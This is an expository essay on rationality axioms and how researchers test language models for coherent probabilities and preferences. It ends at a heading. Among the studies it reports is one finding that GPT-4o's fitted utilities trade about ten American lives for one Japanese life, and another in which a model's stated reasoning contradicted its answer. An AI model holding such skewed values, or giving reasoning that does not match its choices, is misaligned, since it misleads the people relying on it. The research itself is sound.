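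For probabilities, the penalty is the sure loss. For budgets, it is one minus Afriat's index, which is the largest fraction of each budget we can count without finding a contradiction. In the example with two budgets of $30, the index is 0.8, because $24 is 80% of $30, so the penalty is 0.2. The index can miss a violation when two baskets cost exactly the same, but Andrews proves that random prices avoid this with probability one if the model always spends its whole budget. For Echenique and Saito's condition, Andrews shrinks the larger holding in every comparison by a common factor until the violation disappears. Twelve tickets have to shrink to six, so the factor and the penalty are both 0.5.

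Andrews argues that these tests are better than a list of separate checks because each theorem is an "if and only if" statement. Once a model passes, no further test of the same answers could show that it fell short of that standard of rationality. This is correct, but it applies only to the answers collected, not to the model in general, and the sure loss can rise as a researcher adds events to the list. It also applies only to the standard tested. None of the three theorems involves new evidence, so a model could pass all three tests and never revise a credence.

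Andrews stresses a different limit, that coherence does not determine which goals a model pursues. A model that passes a coherence test behaves as if it had some probabilities and utilities, but both could be terrible. Penalties for incoherence could therefore only supplement other training.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as one agent. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. But Andrews counts it as a violation if the model answers the same problem differently when the wording changes. That distinction seems reasonable, though a model changes its answers for both reasons, and a sentence added to the prompt may be either a rewording or a new role.

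### Preferences among five hundred outcomes

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, and the researchers combined the answers into a probability of choosing one outcome over the other. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ around it, so that

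P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair, a quarter of all triples would be cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, as in comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

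The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. So the utilities predict some choices outside the question format used to fit them, though this doesn't settle whether such a utility is a real goal.

The same experiments illustrate Andrews's caveat about goals. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life, a preference that can be as coherent as any other.

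A smaller study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), used tests designed for people on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and reached a similar result about transitivity. The models generally satisfied it, and violations occurred only in versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions.

Andrews describes a study in which Chen and colleagues (2023) ran Afriat's test on GPT-3.5. The model divided budgets between two goods in four settings, including risk and food. Its average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997 in each setting, higher than people score in similar experiments. Andrews thinks problems with more goods and more budgets would be harder to pass. In a later study that Andrews cites, telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made it violate the axiom considerably more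 often.

### Making an outcome slightly better

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) questions whether Mazeika and colleagues found coherent values in language models. It cites the view that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. That view is too strong, because no utility function fits a cycle, and the models could have produced many cycles. But the paper's own experiment tests for a kind of incoherence that the earlier one would mostly have missed.

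They took outcomes from the original list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying one feature. They discarded sets whose order was unclear, which left 100. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times. If a model ranks version 5 above version 4, it should choose version 5 over a rival outcome at least as often as it chooses version 4 over that rival. A model that chooses version 4 over the rival, the rival over version 5, and version 5 over version 4 has a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues may have found so few cycles because triples drawn at random from 500 varied outcomes seldom include two that are nearly alike.

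When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two versions directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the seven-step comparisons with a rival rose without a drop. The table gives that percentage for models the researchers tested both with and without reasoning (writing out a chain of thought before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
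|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, but larger models weren't reliably better. The smallest GPT-5.4 model did better with reasoning than the largest did without it, and the middle one beat the largest both with and without reasoning. Models did worst on outcomes about religion and personal freedom and best on those about living things and species.

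The measure is so strict that if a model chooses version 4 over a rival in all 20 trials and version 5 in 19, the whole sequence fails, though a utility with some random variation would often produce that result. An untuned version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1% of the time even though its choices followed a rising or falling trend very closely, which suggests that many of its failures were tiny. But Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually chose one way nearly every time, so some of the drops must be real reversals. The two studies are compatible because models seem to have a fairly stable ranking of very different outcomes and a much less stable one when small differences matter.

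### Testing the four axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms separately. In several model families, models that reason before answering satisfied the axioms more often. The significance of this result depends on the questions the models were asked.

To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. Models could say they were indifferent. They counted a different choice the second time or a refusal to compare as a violation, so the test mostly detects whether the order of the options matters. To test transitivity, they looked for cycles in the models' preferences among three options, some of which involved moral choices, such as telling a lie that saves a life.

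To test continuity, the researchers had the model choose between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. They raised p from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and the model passed if it switched options exactly once. To test independence, they checked whether mixing the same third prize into both options reversed the model's choice. In their example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both.

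In their examples for the last two axioms, the prompt also told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction correctly has to pass, so these questions test whether it can compare averages when told to and reveal little about any preferences of its own. The independence example would be too easy even without the instruction, because the first option is at least as good however the gamble turns out, so someone with Allais's preferences would also choose it. To detect those preferences, a test has to include a choice in which one option is certain.

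Tak and colleagues also offered $30 for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One had 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other had 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. Tak and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances that expected utility theory doesn't allow. However, a Bayes rational agent who thinks the unknown urn has fewer red balls than black would make the same choice. To rule that out, they would have to offer the bet on black as well. An agent who strictly prefers the known urn for both colours would need credences below 0.5 in both red and black for the unknown urn, although the ball is certain to be one or the other.

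Some answers depended heavily on the prompt. One model that seemed neutral between the urns was mostly choosing by the order in which they appeared. When the researchers told a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to answer as a frightened person, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. If the frightened person counts as a new role, by Andrews's rule the model has become a different, very cautious agent.

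A model's written reasoning doesn't always explain its choice either. When asked whether it would prefer $20 or $30, another version of Qwen3 reasoned at length that it couldn't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. Mazeika and colleagues allowed only "A" or "B" as answers, so the model couldn't have answered "Indifferent" in their format.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

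When models state probabilities, researchers can look for sure losses directly. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models separately about logically related events, such as an event and its negation, and checked whether the answers satisfied ten relations that the probability axioms require. They measured each violation by the profit a hypothetical trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. They counted a pair of forecasts as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its negation.

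Paleka and colleagues' profit formula is more sensitive near 0 and 1 than the sure loss in Andrews's proposal. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in an event and its negation give the same sure loss as credences of 0.89 and 0.01, which is 0.05 per unit staked. The profit formula gives about 0.01 for the first pair and about 0.057 for the second. The higher score for the second pair seems right for a forecaster, because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

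On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, violated the negation rule in 58% of cases and gave noticeably different answers to two wordings of the same question in 56%. It broke the averaging constraint, which here ties an event's probability to its probabilities if some other event does or doesn't happen, in 47% of cases. It gave all these answers without receiving any evidence, so the failures concern its conditional probabilities and don't show how it would update.

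Models with more coherent forecasts were also more accurate on average. But when Paleka and colleagues asked a model several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the sure loss, the forecasts became more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, with no reliable improvement on other rules or in accuracy. The researchers also note that a forecaster can pass three of the ten checks, including negation, by giving every event a probability of 50%. Training models on penalties for incoherence may therefore not make them more accurate.

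De Finetti's full test is harder to cheat, and Andrews and Sarkar ran it on 15 models in 2026. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability of each event in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't see its other answers. They did this for 100 combinations of a stock and a day.

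A forecaster that answered 50% every time would have a sure loss of 0.25 per unit staked. Someone could sell it a quarter of a $1 ticket on each of the four ranges, collect 50 cents in total, and pay out 25 cents whatever happened. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, did not do much better, with an average sure loss of 0.199. GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights that OpenAI released in August 2025, was more coherent than all 14 other models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its average sure loss was 0.002. By the second meaning of the sure loss, on average none of its probabilities would have had to move by more than about 0.2 percentage points to be coherent.

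Even a loss of 0.002 is too large to be due to rounding, which could account for at most 0.00005. It isn't random variation either, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time. The loss is still small, but a short program that reported the proportion of the 60 returns in each range would have no sure loss, and nobody would say that it had beliefs about the stock. Strangely, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the researchers told it to begin with those proportions and then use its judgement.

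Andrews and Sarkar also varied the events and the prompt for this model:

- Asking about two stocks or several days together made it less coherent, and the effect remained when they kept the number of events the same and only made the logical links between them tighter.
- Naming the company, or adding a news headline about it, also made it less coherent, although both gave it more information.
- Adding an irrelevant note from the user, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning, usually made things worse. The note with one of the largest effects read, in part, "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Some notes increased the sure loss about tenfold.
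- Asking about all 14 events in a single conversation reduced the sure loss almost to what rounding would produce.

The gut feeling's effect makes sense if the note pulled every answer towards 70%. Two complementary events with true credences of 0.5 would both go up, and if each rose to 0.55 the sure loss would be 0.05. The effect of asking everything at once is harder to interpret. The model can evidently give coherent answers when it gets all the questions together. Those answers may reflect stable credences that don't show up in separate conversations, or the model may be calculating numbers that fit together on the spot. The researchers could test this by putting all 14 questions in several conversations with different irrelevant notes, and checking whether the answers were the same each time as well as coherent.

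These profits were hypothetical, because nobody traded with the models. Andrews cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who observed that someone could exploit a model's incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and its cyclic preferences with money pumps. They proposed repairing a model's outputs afterwards so that neither would work. The system as a whole would then pass the tests, even though the model inside it had not changed.

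### Whether models update as Bayesians do

The tests so far concern credences and preferences at a single time, not updating. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models fail to update correctly by Bayes' rule. They then trained models to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions, and the models improved greatly, even on tasks they had not been trained on. Such a test can detect much more than Molavi's analyst could, because an experimenter who designs the task can specify how likely each piece of evidence is.

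Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models' predictions against a version of the averaging constraint called the martingale property, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model gives the next coin toss a 0.6 probability of landing heads. If it would give heads 0.7 on the following toss after heads and 0.3 after tails, it violates the property, because its average prediction for that toss is 0.54 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) rather than 0.6. Kim and colleagues found such violations in models' predictions and reduced them with further training. Their method avoids the problem of the signal that never occurs, because the probability of each next observation comes from the model's own predictions.

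*Everything Is Prediction* presents this property (the current prediction equals the average future one) as something any Bayesian predictor must have, along with indifference to the order of past observations. It notes that language models only partly pass such tests. For instance, rearranging the examples in a prompt changes their predictions. But neither condition follows from Bayes rationality alone. Someone who is certain that heads and tails alternate will predict heads after tails and tails after heads. Their current prediction never equals their average future one, and the order of past tosses matters to them, yet they conditionalize perfectly. A failed test shows a violation of Bayes rationality only if the model's prior treats order as irrelevant. That assumption is fair when the prompt describes tosses of one coin, but doubtful for most text.

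Training can make models more coherent. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models on artificial text. The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent at first but gradually became coherent as the models trained further on text they had generated themselves.

A model could still have coherent credences and orderly preferences and act on neither. Andrews describes experiments by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that these didn't fully explain the models' choices. Either the models had credences other than those they stated, or something besides credences and utilities was affecting their choices. Echenique and Saito's condition could help to separate these possibilities, because researchers can use it to test for credences from choices alone, but in August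 2026 Andrews knew of nobody who had tried it on a language model.

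## Savage's chooser, who ranks every possible act

Echenique and Saito's condition applies to a short list of purchases. Savage's 1954 theorem starts instead from a ranking of every conceivable act. As Andrews notes, no one observes such a ranking in finite data, but an observer who had it could learn much more from it. Savage proved that a ranking that satisfies his axioms orders acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability function for the states and a utility function for the outcomes that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Among his predecessors, according to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), Ramsey and de Finetti relied on assumptions about utility, while von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given.

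### Acts as lists of outcomes

Savage treats an act as a function from states to outcomes, which lists what the agent would get in each state. The walker deciding about an umbrella has two states, rain and no rain, and three outcomes, so there are nine acts, and Savage's chooser ranks all of them. The walker can perform only two, taking the umbrella or leaving it. Two more, such as having the umbrella exactly when it rains, would require knowing the weather in advance. The other five are impossible because each includes a miserable wet walk on a dry day or a very comfortable walk without an umbrella in the rain.

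An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. In plain words, the axioms are:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- State independence: if the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers it given any event, except events that make no difference to its choices.
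- Prize independence: if the agent would rather win a prize on rain than on snow, it would still rather bet on rain if we changed the prize.
- Non-triviality: the agent prefers some act to some other act.
- Small events: if the agent prefers f to g, then for any outcome we name, we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that putting that outcome into f or g on one of them wouldn't change the preference.

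A seventh axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many possible outcomes.

These axioms imply the version of the sure-thing principle that applied to the juror halfway through a trial. Suppose an agent prefers f to g if it rains and also if it doesn't. The agent then prefers g with its rainy outcomes replaced by those of f to g itself. Replacing the dry outcomes as well gives f, which the agent prefers to the mixed act. By transitivity, the agent prefers f to g without knowing the weather.

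### From bets to credences and utilities

In the first half of the proof, Savage defines "more probable" through bets. If the walker would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads, with a box of chocolates as the prize for either bet, rain counts as more probable than heads for the walker. Prize independence guarantees that the walker would have the same preference if the prize were a bottle of wine.

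To get a number, we can toss the coin four times. Suppose the walker doesn't care which of the 16 possible sequences of heads and tails to bet on. Each sequence then has a probability of 1/16, and we can offer the chocolates either on rain or on a chosen set of sequences.

| Alternative to betting on rain | Walker bets on | Credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 8 sequences | The sequences | At most 0.5 |
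| Any of 4 sequences | The sequences | At most 0.25 |
| Any of 2 sequences | Rain | At least 0.125 |
| Any of 3 sequences | Rain | At least 0.1875 |

After four choices, we know the walker's credence is between 0.1875 and 0.25. Each extra toss allows another choice, which halves the range, and only one number fits the infinite series of choices. This method is better than selling rain tickets at different prices because both options offer the same prize, so we don't need to know how much the walker values it.

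The other half of the proof turns each act into a lottery by giving every outcome the probability of the event that would bring it about. Savage shows that the agent's preferences among these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so their theorem supplies the utilities. The comfortable walk still has a utility of 7, but the 70% chance that determines it now comes from the walker's own bets.

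According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, on the normative reading, anyone who accepts the axioms should act as if they had a single definite set of credences, whatever their philosophy of probability.

### Ellsberg's urn

The axioms do exclude some behaviour. The best-known example comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one at random, and you can bet on its colour in these ways:

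| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. By Savage's definition, preferring A to B makes red more probable than black. Preferring D to C makes "black or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow". Subtracting the probability of yellow from both sides makes black more probable than red, so no credences fit both preferences. The two preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because A and B have the same outcome on yellow, and changing that shared outcome from $0 to $100 turns A into C and B into D.

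Someone who was indifferent in both cases might pick A and D without breaking any axiom. To exclude this, we can raise the prizes in B and C to $101. If a person who prefers more money to less still chooses A and D, those two choices contradict expected utility. This holds even if money is worth more to them when a certain colour comes up, because whatever $100 on yellow adds to the value of D, it also adds to the value of C.

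Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, says that many reasonable people don't wish to obey the axioms in such situations. Their behaviour is deliberate and follows a simple rule, yet nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from it, even roughly. Theorists have since devised rival representations for such choosers, some of which don't use probability. Bradley reports that most of Savage's supporters call the choices irrational, but considers them both rational and compatible with the axioms. Counting the discomfort of unknown odds as part of the outcome would be one way to make them compatible, but the choices would then no longer test the axioms, as with regret in Allais's example.

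### Axioms that no record can refute

An observer can show just as quickly that someone violates some of the other axioms. Three choices in a cycle violate transitivity. Someone who bets on rain when the prize is chocolates but on snow when the prize is wine violates prize independence, as long as neither choice was a tie.

No finite record could show a violation of the small-events axiom. Suppose someone refuses a dollar if it comes with a one-in-a-million chance of death. The axiom requires only that they would accept it at some smaller chance, so even if they also refuse at one in a billion, they might accept at one in a trillion. Nor could a finite record show a violation of non-triviality, because an agent that has been indifferent in every comparison so far may still have a preference in the next. And if preference means what an agent would choose when forced to choose, no record could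 show a violation of completeness either.

Philosophers call an axiom structural if it is there to make the mathematics work. According to Bradley, Patrick Suppes counted only non-triviality and small events as structural, and James Joyce added completeness and the assumption that the agent ranks every possible list of outcomes. Maximizing expected utility doesn't require the small-events axiom, since the walker who distinguishes only rain from no rain can do it while violating the axiom, because neither event is small enough. The axiom matters because it makes the credences unique. Without finer and finer events to compare with rain, many credences would fit the walker's choices.

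The behavioural axioms rule out patterns of choice, while the structural axioms narrow a range of possible credences to a single number. An observer who reports that an agent's credence in rain is exactly 0.2 is relying on choices nobody has observed.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Many of those choices involve impossible acts, and we can't drop them. Bradley prefers £100 to a case of wine in general, but would prefer the wine if inflation were high. This violates state independence, because the value of these outcomes depends on the state. The natural fix is to describe the outcomes more finely, as "£100 when inflation is low" and "£100 when inflation is high". But Savage's chooser ranks every assignment of outcomes to states, including the impossible act that gives "£100 when inflation is low" in a state where inflation is high.

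The economist Robert Aumann raised this objection in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that an outcome is ultimately an experience, whose value doesn't depend on its cause, and that impossible acts serve as "something like construction lines in geometry". Bradley rejects both answers. Amusement is usually better than sadness, but not when a close friend has just died. In a decision about life insurance, one outcome is being dead while the policy pays out. It is hard to see why rationality would require anyone to have a view about getting that outcome in a state where they are alive.

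Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, show how quickly the hypothetical acts multiply. If we assume nothing about what causes what, each state has to specify the outcome of every available act. With two available acts and three outcomes, there are 3², or 9, such states. Savage's acts assign one of the three outcomes to each state, so there are 3⁹, or 19,683, of them. These form nearly 194 million pairs, and the agent faces only one of those pairs.

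Gilboa and colleagues give the example of Mary, who leaves her job for another. We could model her choice with states that describe only her future salary, or with states that also describe her colleagues, her chances of promotion and how those depend on her effort. Nobody can tell from her decision which model she has in mind. If we say that Mary satisfies Savage's axioms, we may mean only that she satisfies them in some model, and Gilboa and colleagues call this claim weak and perhaps vacuous. But everyone agrees what the states are for a draw from an urn, which is why Ellsberg could find a violation. Bradley adds that an observer who asks the agent how it sees its options is no longer relying on behaviour alone, and could just as well ask what it prefers.

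### The same choices with different credences

Even if an agent ranks every possible act and satisfies all of Savage's axioms, we can't infer its credences from that ranking unless we assume that each outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state.

An agent might have a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather. Act f has utility 12 in rain and 0 in dry weather, while act g has utility 3 in rain and 7 in dry weather. We could then change the credences to 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in dry weather, and divide every utility in rain by 3.

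| Credences in rain and dry weather | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 7 = 2.5 |

The change halves the expected utility of every act, so the ranking stays the same. In general, the ranking doesn't change if we multiply each state's probability by a positive number, which can differ between states, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Savage's uniqueness result is correct, but it covers only representations that use one utility function for all states.

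State independence and prize independence don't exclude the new pair, because dividing all the utilities in the rain by 3 doesn't change which outcomes the agent prefers there. And since both pairs represent the same preferences among acts, no axiom about those preferences can exclude only one of them.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with two currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 300 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and winning a dollar in the second. Suppose also that each extra unit of money is always worth as much to the agent as the last. If a dollar has the same utility in both states, the states are equally probable. But the agent is also indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first state and 300 yen in the second, so if a yen has the same utility in both states, their probabilities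 are 0.75 and 0.25. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) notes that both representations satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

Assuming constant utility is sometimes clearly wrong. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness. She is indifferent about buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery is 0.9. But she would enjoy money more if they could spend it together. If each dollar would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered, her credence is only 0.75.

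Karni (2008) concludes in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that even if an agent has credences that obey the probability axioms, and its choices obey Savage's axioms, the claim that Savage's probabilities are those credences is "untestable" from its choices among acts. Ramsey's way of finding an event with a credence of 0.5 doesn't avoid the problem. According to Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, it assumes that the agent doesn't care whether the event happens, which choices among acts can't establish.

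Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that this freedom would let us attribute the same prior to every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms. If there are finitely many states, for example, the prior could make them all equally probable. The agent's preferences don't even determine which states have a credence of zero. Someone who ignores what a life insurance policy pays after their death may be certain of surviving, or may have no use for the money when dead. But in every state that affects the agent's choices, the utilities give the same order of outcomes and the same attitude to risk in all these representations.

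Watching the agent learn doesn't show which description is correct either. Suppose evidence arrives that is three times as likely in rain as in dry weather. The credence of 0.5 in rain rises to 0.75, and the credence of 0.75 rises to 0.9. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1, with the utilities in the rain divided by 3, give the same ranking as credences of 0.75 and 0.25 with the original utilities. The two descriptions therefore predict the same choices both before and after the evidence.

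*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) mentions an early view among theorists that this isn't a problem. That view is reasonable if credences are only a device for summarizing choices, since either pair will do, but not if we want to know what the woman thinks of her husband's chances. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

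### Ways to pin the credences down

Most proposed remedies give the observer more than a ranking of Savage's acts. The simplest is to ask agents for their credences and trust the answers. Another is to ask what they would choose if the states had specified probabilities, but then the observer has to rely on hypothetical choices.

In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze suggested looking at agents who can influence which state occurs. Baccelli explains how this can single out one set of probabilities. Changing an agent's credences in rain and no rain from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25 multiplies them by 1.5 and 0.5. Suppose that under another act the agent would try to make rain more likely, raising its probability to 0.8 and leaving 0.2 for no rain. The same factors would turn these into 1.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3. Scaling them back to 1 would lower the value of this act relative to the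 others and could change the agent's ranking. With enough acts of this kind, only one set of probabilities fits the ranking. The argument assumes that any disutility of the agent's effort is the same for every act, and that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the act that led to it.

Karni also lets agents influence events. In his theory, someone might exercise to reduce the risk of a heart attack, take a blood test before deciding how much to exercise, and buy insurance that pays out after an attack. Some insurance would leave the person equally well off with or without an attack. An observer can identify such insurance from the person's choices, without assuming that equal sums of money are equally good in both cases. Karni then derives a unique prior and the posteriors that follow from it by Bayes' rule.

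Tsakas keeps to ordinary bets but adds a second unknown. Suppose the sick man is in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She may care very much whether he recovers, but if he does, she has no reason to care which treatment he received. So a bet on the drug that counts only if he recovers shows her credence that he got the drug, given recovery. Suppose this is 0.6, and a similar bet gives 0.4 if he remains paralysed. Her overall credence that he got the drug is 0.5, which must be the average of 0.6 and 0.4, weighted by her credences in recovery and paralysis. Her overall credence in recovery is therefore 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, it is 0.4 if he got the placebo, and this is also her credence that he would recover without any trial.

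The method assumes that she doesn't care how her husband recovered, instead of assuming that she values money equally whether or not he recovers. The new assumption is much more plausible, but it is still an assumption about what she values. Tsakas compares the drug to an instrumental variable, which economists also use to replace a doubtful assumption with a safer one.

### Is coherence enough, and is it necessary?

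According to *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa 2014), many economic theorists accept that people often break Savage's axioms but hold that rational people wouldn't. Gilboa and colleagues argue that satisfying the axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for having rational beliefs.

To show that it isn't sufficient, they describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the world's best economists. After failing his exams, he conditionalizes correctly and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. He may satisfy every axiom, but he is deluded. A ban on complete certainty wouldn't fix this. If he began with odds of a million to one that he was a genius, and failing was a hundred times as likely for a non-genius, his odds would still be ten thousand to one after he failed.

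Bayesians can accept this example, because Savage's theorem concerns only consistency. But then they have to give up the idea that satisfying the axioms makes a belief reasonable, and add a condition about evidence.

The argument that coherence isn't necessary begins with two coins, one that you have tossed 1,000 times and seen land heads 500 times, and one that you know nothing about. A Bayesian who sees no reason to favour either side gives heads a credence of 0.5 for both coins, although only one of these credences rests on evidence. The usual reply is that the difference appears when the Bayesian learns more. Suppose that before any tosses you treated every possible chance of heads as equally likely for each coin, and you now see each coin land heads ten times in a row. Your credence in heads on the next toss rises to about 0.92 for the unfamiliar coin and about 0.505 for the familiar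 one.

This answers the complaint that Bayesians can't represent the difference, but Gilboa and colleagues reply that it only moves the problem, because you now need a prior over the coin's possible chances of heads. Symmetry at least suggests a prior for a coin, but it suggests nothing useful about a war. Gilboa and colleagues imagine asking Bob to choose between a sure prize and a bet on whether there will be a nuclear war in Asia within five years. Bob has no preference until he has thought about how likely war is, and it would be strange if he had one sooner. Savage's method derives beliefs from preferences, so it can't help someone who needs the beliefs to form the preferences.

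A Bayesian can answer that Bob has to choose, since turning down the bet is also a choice. Gilboa and colleagues agree that he will choose, but deny that his choices must therefore satisfy the axioms. Bob can use most of the axioms to justify one preference by appeal to others, but completeness only requires him to have a preference and gives him no way to find one. When his reasons conflict, the only known way to guarantee that he satisfies every axiom is to pick a probability and a utility function and calculate expected utilities, so he needs a prior to begin with.

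Defenders of the axioms also argue that evolution or competition eliminates agents who violate them. Gilboa and colleagues think this is most plausible for situations that recur often, such as judging whether meat has gone bad. In those situations people have enough experience to form sensible probabilities anyway. The argument is much weaker for something as new as global warming.

Gilboa and colleagues object to requiring a prior about everything. They accept Bayesian methods for a limited problem, especially one that resembles earlier problems, and they don't dispute that someone with probabilistic beliefs should maximize expected utility. A Bayesian thinks Bob should accept even an arbitrary number to ensure that his choices are consistent, because without one his bets may violate the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and colleagues think it can be more rational for him to admit that he doesn't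 know.

Gilboa proposes calling a choice irrational for someone if an analysis they could have done at the time would embarrass them. People whose answers change with the wording of a question are usually embarrassed, and none of his students has tried to defend such answers. Many people who prefer the known odds in Ellsberg's examples keep that preference after someone explains the sure-thing principle to them, so by this standard they are rational. Gilboa accepts the odd consequence that if two people make the same choices and only one is clever enough to see what is wrong with them, only the clever one is irrational. An observer with Savage's complete ranking of acts couldn't tell which person was irrational.

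## Two agents with the same preferences and different beliefs

If an outcome can be worth more to an agent in one state than in another, many different credences fit the agent's ranking of acts in Savage's framework. These credences all obey the probability axioms, but Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that this depends on assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. If the agent may follow another rule, the same preferences also fit credences that aren't probabilities.

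Suppose Ann is Bayes rational, has a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow, and values every dollar equally. She can have either $1.50 for certain or a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. The ticket has an expected value of $1, so she takes the $1.50.

Zoe values money as Ann does, but her credences run from 1 to 10. Zoe's credence in anything is 9 times Ann's, plus 1, which is the function Zynda uses. Zoe's credence is 1.9 in rain and 9.1 in dry weather. These add up to 11, but her credence that it will either rain or stay dry is 10, so she violates the probability axioms.

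If Zoe multiplied credences by utilities and added up the results, as Ann does, she would sometimes choose differently from Ann. The ticket would be worth 1.9 × 10 = 19 to her and the $1.50 would be worth 11 × 1.5 = 16.5, so she would take the ticket. Suppose instead that, for each state, she multiplies the utility by her credence and subtracts the utility from the product, then adds up the results.

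| | Ann | Zoe |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Credence in dry weather | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Value of the ticket | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1.9 × 10 − 10 = 9 |
| Value of $1.50 for certain | 1.5 | (1.9 × 1.5 − 1.5) + (9.1 × 1.5 − 1.5) = 13.5 |
| Choice | $1.50 | $1.50 |

This works for every act, because (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu. Zoe's value for an act is nine times Ann's, so they rank all acts in the same order. If Ann satisfies Savage's axioms, so does Zoe. Savage's uniqueness result doesn't exclude Zoe, because it covers only agents who maximize expected utility.

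### The missing premise

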